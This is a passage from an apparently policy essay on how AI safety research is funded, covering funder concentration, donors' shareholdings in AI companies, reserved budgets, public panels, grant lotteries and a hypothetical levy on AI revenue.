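1 ÷ (s<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + s<sub>3</sub><sup>2</sup> + …)

If five funders each provide 20% of a field's funding, the effective number of funders is five. If one provides 80% and the other four provide 5% each, the effective number is about 1.5. The second field still has five funders, but a researcher whom the largest one rejects has few other places to apply.

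### Donors with shares in AI companies

The formula treats every funder as independent, which is doubtful when funders' wealth comes from the same companies. Suppose that three of the five equal funders hold most of their assets in one AI company and tend to take the same view of its interests. Counting them as a single funder with 60% of the money lowers the effective number of funders from 5 to about 2.3.

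Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest donors to AI safety. It gives mainly on behalf of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune comes largely from Facebook, now Meta. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic and has since moved that stake into a non-profit vehicle. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

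Other donors have similar ties. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety research through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is in the company's shares. If they give even part of it to AI safety, wealth from Anthropic could pay for much of the outside research on the dangers of its products.

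The OpenAI Foundation has the closest tie, because it controls OpenAI as well as owning part of it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation's stake was about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation therefore has to oversee the company, protect its own endowment and choose research to fund that might damage both.

Moving shares into a charity removes the personal profit but not the whole conflict of interest. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion in one AI company's shares and gives away 5% of that, or $500 million, each year. If it funds a study that leads to new restrictions and the shares fall by 10%, it loses $1 billion and has $50 million less to give each year. Nobody at the foundation becomes poorer, but its staff may reasonably think of the good that $50 million could have done. Selling the shares and investing the proceeds more widely would remove most of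 this pressure.

Like the donors behind AI evaluators, these donors may care more about preventing a catastrophe than about profit, so any bias would probably favour research on catastrophic risks over everyday harms. A company might be happy with part of that agenda and alarmed by the rest.

Whether donors count as separate therefore depends on the research question. Coefficient Giving and an AI company may have quite different motives for funding a study of whether models can deceive their developers, and having both makes the field less fragile. But if a study might lead a government to ban a profitable product, two donors with shares in its maker offer less protection than two without a shared financial interest. Public funders that rely on philanthropic partners could ask them to disclose their holdings in AI companies and name the people who make their grant decisions.

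#### A public programme with philanthropic money

NSF tried such a partnership in 2023. Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme offered up to $20 million, partly funded by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. The programme supported research on keeping AI systems safe in conditions their training had not covered.

One unusually good rule in the call excluded projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of making a system better at ordinary tasks. This kept public and charitable money for research that companies had less reason to fund. But the programme was aimed at technical research, so a study of how people come to depend on a chatbot would have been a poor fit. Philanthropic money therefore avoided one kind of agenda bias without broadening the range of subjects studied.

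NSF announced the first $10.9 million of awards in October 2023. The call's second and last deadline passed in January 2024, so the programme is no longer a regular source of new grants. A partnership that depends on a donor's interest and an agency's current priorities can end even if neither partner does anything wrong.

### Reserved budgets

A separate budget, like Italy's for rare diseases, lets proposals on a neglected subject compete only with each other. As the earlier arithmetic showed, such a budget works best if it starts before one line of research is far ahead of its competitor.

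UKRI uses a looser version for its gambling grants. It invites proposals on any question about gambling harm, then balances the topics and regions it supports across the whole programme. This lets officials reject a poor proposal on a neglected topic, but it also lets them neglect the topic again without saying so, which outsiders could check more easily if there were a published minimum.

Suppose an AI safety programme has £20 million and reserves 15% for research on how products affect their users. At £450,000 a project, the £3 million would pay for six projects. If only two good proposals arrive, the funder could spend the remaining money on training, data collection and small pilot studies, then hold another competition when more people are ready to apply. It should not approve four bad proposals or return the money to the main competition.

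The hard part of reserving budgets is deciding which subjects qualify. Companies could lobby for a reserved budget as easily as for a phrase in a call for proposals, and researchers can always find reasons to call their own specialty neglected. Giving each budget an expiry date would help, because someone would have to justify renewing it.

### Public participation

People who use a product or are harmed by it may ask questions that neither companies nor scientists would think of. Britain's James Lind Alliance brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition, and does not let drug companies vote.

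Patients' and clinicians' priorities differ a great deal from what researchers study. In 2015, Sally Crowe and colleagues compared these priorities with registered trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments patients and clinicians prioritised, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. Patients and clinicians more often wanted to know about things like therapy, exercise and how to organise care. The gap between their priorities and the non-commercial trials suggests that public and charitable funders had not fully corrected for industry's preferences.

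The British gambling programme requires applicants to include people with experience of gambling harm in their teams. This can improve a study, but these people join after UKRI has written the funding call. They would have more influence over the research agenda if they also helped to choose the topics.

An AI funder could set up a public panel of chatbot users, parents, teachers, people rejected by automated hiring systems and workers whose employers use AI to monitor them. It should choose some of them at random, since many volunteers are likely to have strong views already or belong to a campaign. The public would probably be better at identifying everyday harms than obscure technical dangers. Few people outside the field would have suggested studying whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, so public panels should supplement expert advice, not replace it.

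### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some grants this way since 2013, and the British Academy began to do so for its small grants in 2022. Reviewers are fairly good at spotting poor proposals but often disagree about which of the good ones is best, and their choice can reflect a preference for famous names or familiar subjects. A random draw prevents both that preference and company lobbying from influencing which of the remaining proposals win.

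A lottery has little effect if most applicants have already been rejected. If the Alignment Project had drawn its 60 winners from its shortlist of 101, each shortlisted team would have had a 59% chance, but about 700 teams would already have been rejected. If reviewers had instead judged 300 applications good enough and drawn 60 of them, each of the 300 would have had a 20% chance, whatever the team's publication record.

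Lotteries do little for a subject that hardly anyone proposes to study. If 30 of those 300 applications concerned harm to users, the draw would select six of them on average and would almost certainly pick at least one. If only three did, there would be a 51% chance that none won. A funder can reserve a budget for the subject and draw lots among the sound proposals on that subject.

### What an AI levy might raise

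No gambling-style levy on AI companies exists to copy, so the following figures are an illustration. Suppose a government charges 0.1% of what companies earn from selling AI products and access to models in its country, and exempts each company's first $100 million. If the remaining revenue is $100 billion, the levy raises

0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million a year

A company with $20.1 billion in sales would pay $20 million, or about 0.1%. That is close to the rate Britain takes from gambling for research, which is £22.1 million, or about 0.13% of the industry's yield. An annual budget of $100 million would be five times the entire budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

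The fund might spend $35 million on the effects of AI products on their users, $30 million on alignment, $15 million on questions about values, and $20 million on computing power and secure access to data. Companies would have no vote on how the money is divided or on the grants. They could give evidence in public, and the fund would publish what they asked for.

Even if a company passed on the whole levy, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by only two cents. But the levy would apply to revenue, so a company would have to pay it even in a year when it made a loss. Gambling operators pay on what they keep after paying out winnings, whereas an AI company would pay on revenue that still has to cover enormous computing bills.

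It would also be hard to decide what counts as AI revenue. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions is easy to charge, but one that adds the same chatbot to a search engine could attribute the income to advertising. If a software firm pays for access to a model and resells it inside its own product, the government might charge the same service twice. Developers who give away their models would pay nothing, even if the models caused harm. Some companies might stop their voluntary grants once they had to pay a levy. If the levy raised $100 million and companies withdrew $40 million in grants, the field would gain $60 million, although independent officials would control the full $100 million.

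Political control is a more serious objection. Italy's programme stalled and California's politicians diverted money, and in neither case did the industry have to win an argument about science. A law could fix each subject's share of the money and give the fund a board with staggered terms, though staggered terms did not protect the National Science Board. Spreading the money across several bodies, such as a research agency, a university consortium and a consumer regulator, would make it harder for one government to redirect all of it at once.

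The fund would also depend on the industry's growth. Its budget would double if AI revenue doubled, and shrink if a finding led to a ban on a popular product. A fall as steep as California's would cut a $100 million budget to $67 million, perhaps in the middle of long studies. The fund could keep a year's spending in reserve to get through a bad period.

Legislators could avoid most of this dependence by setting the total in advance and dividing it among companies by market share. If the total were $100 million, a company with 30% of the market would pay $30 million whether the industry earned $50 billion or $200 billion. The fund would then have no financial stake in the growth of AI companies. But politicians would have to decide whether to raise the total each time costs increased, and companies could lobby them over that decision.
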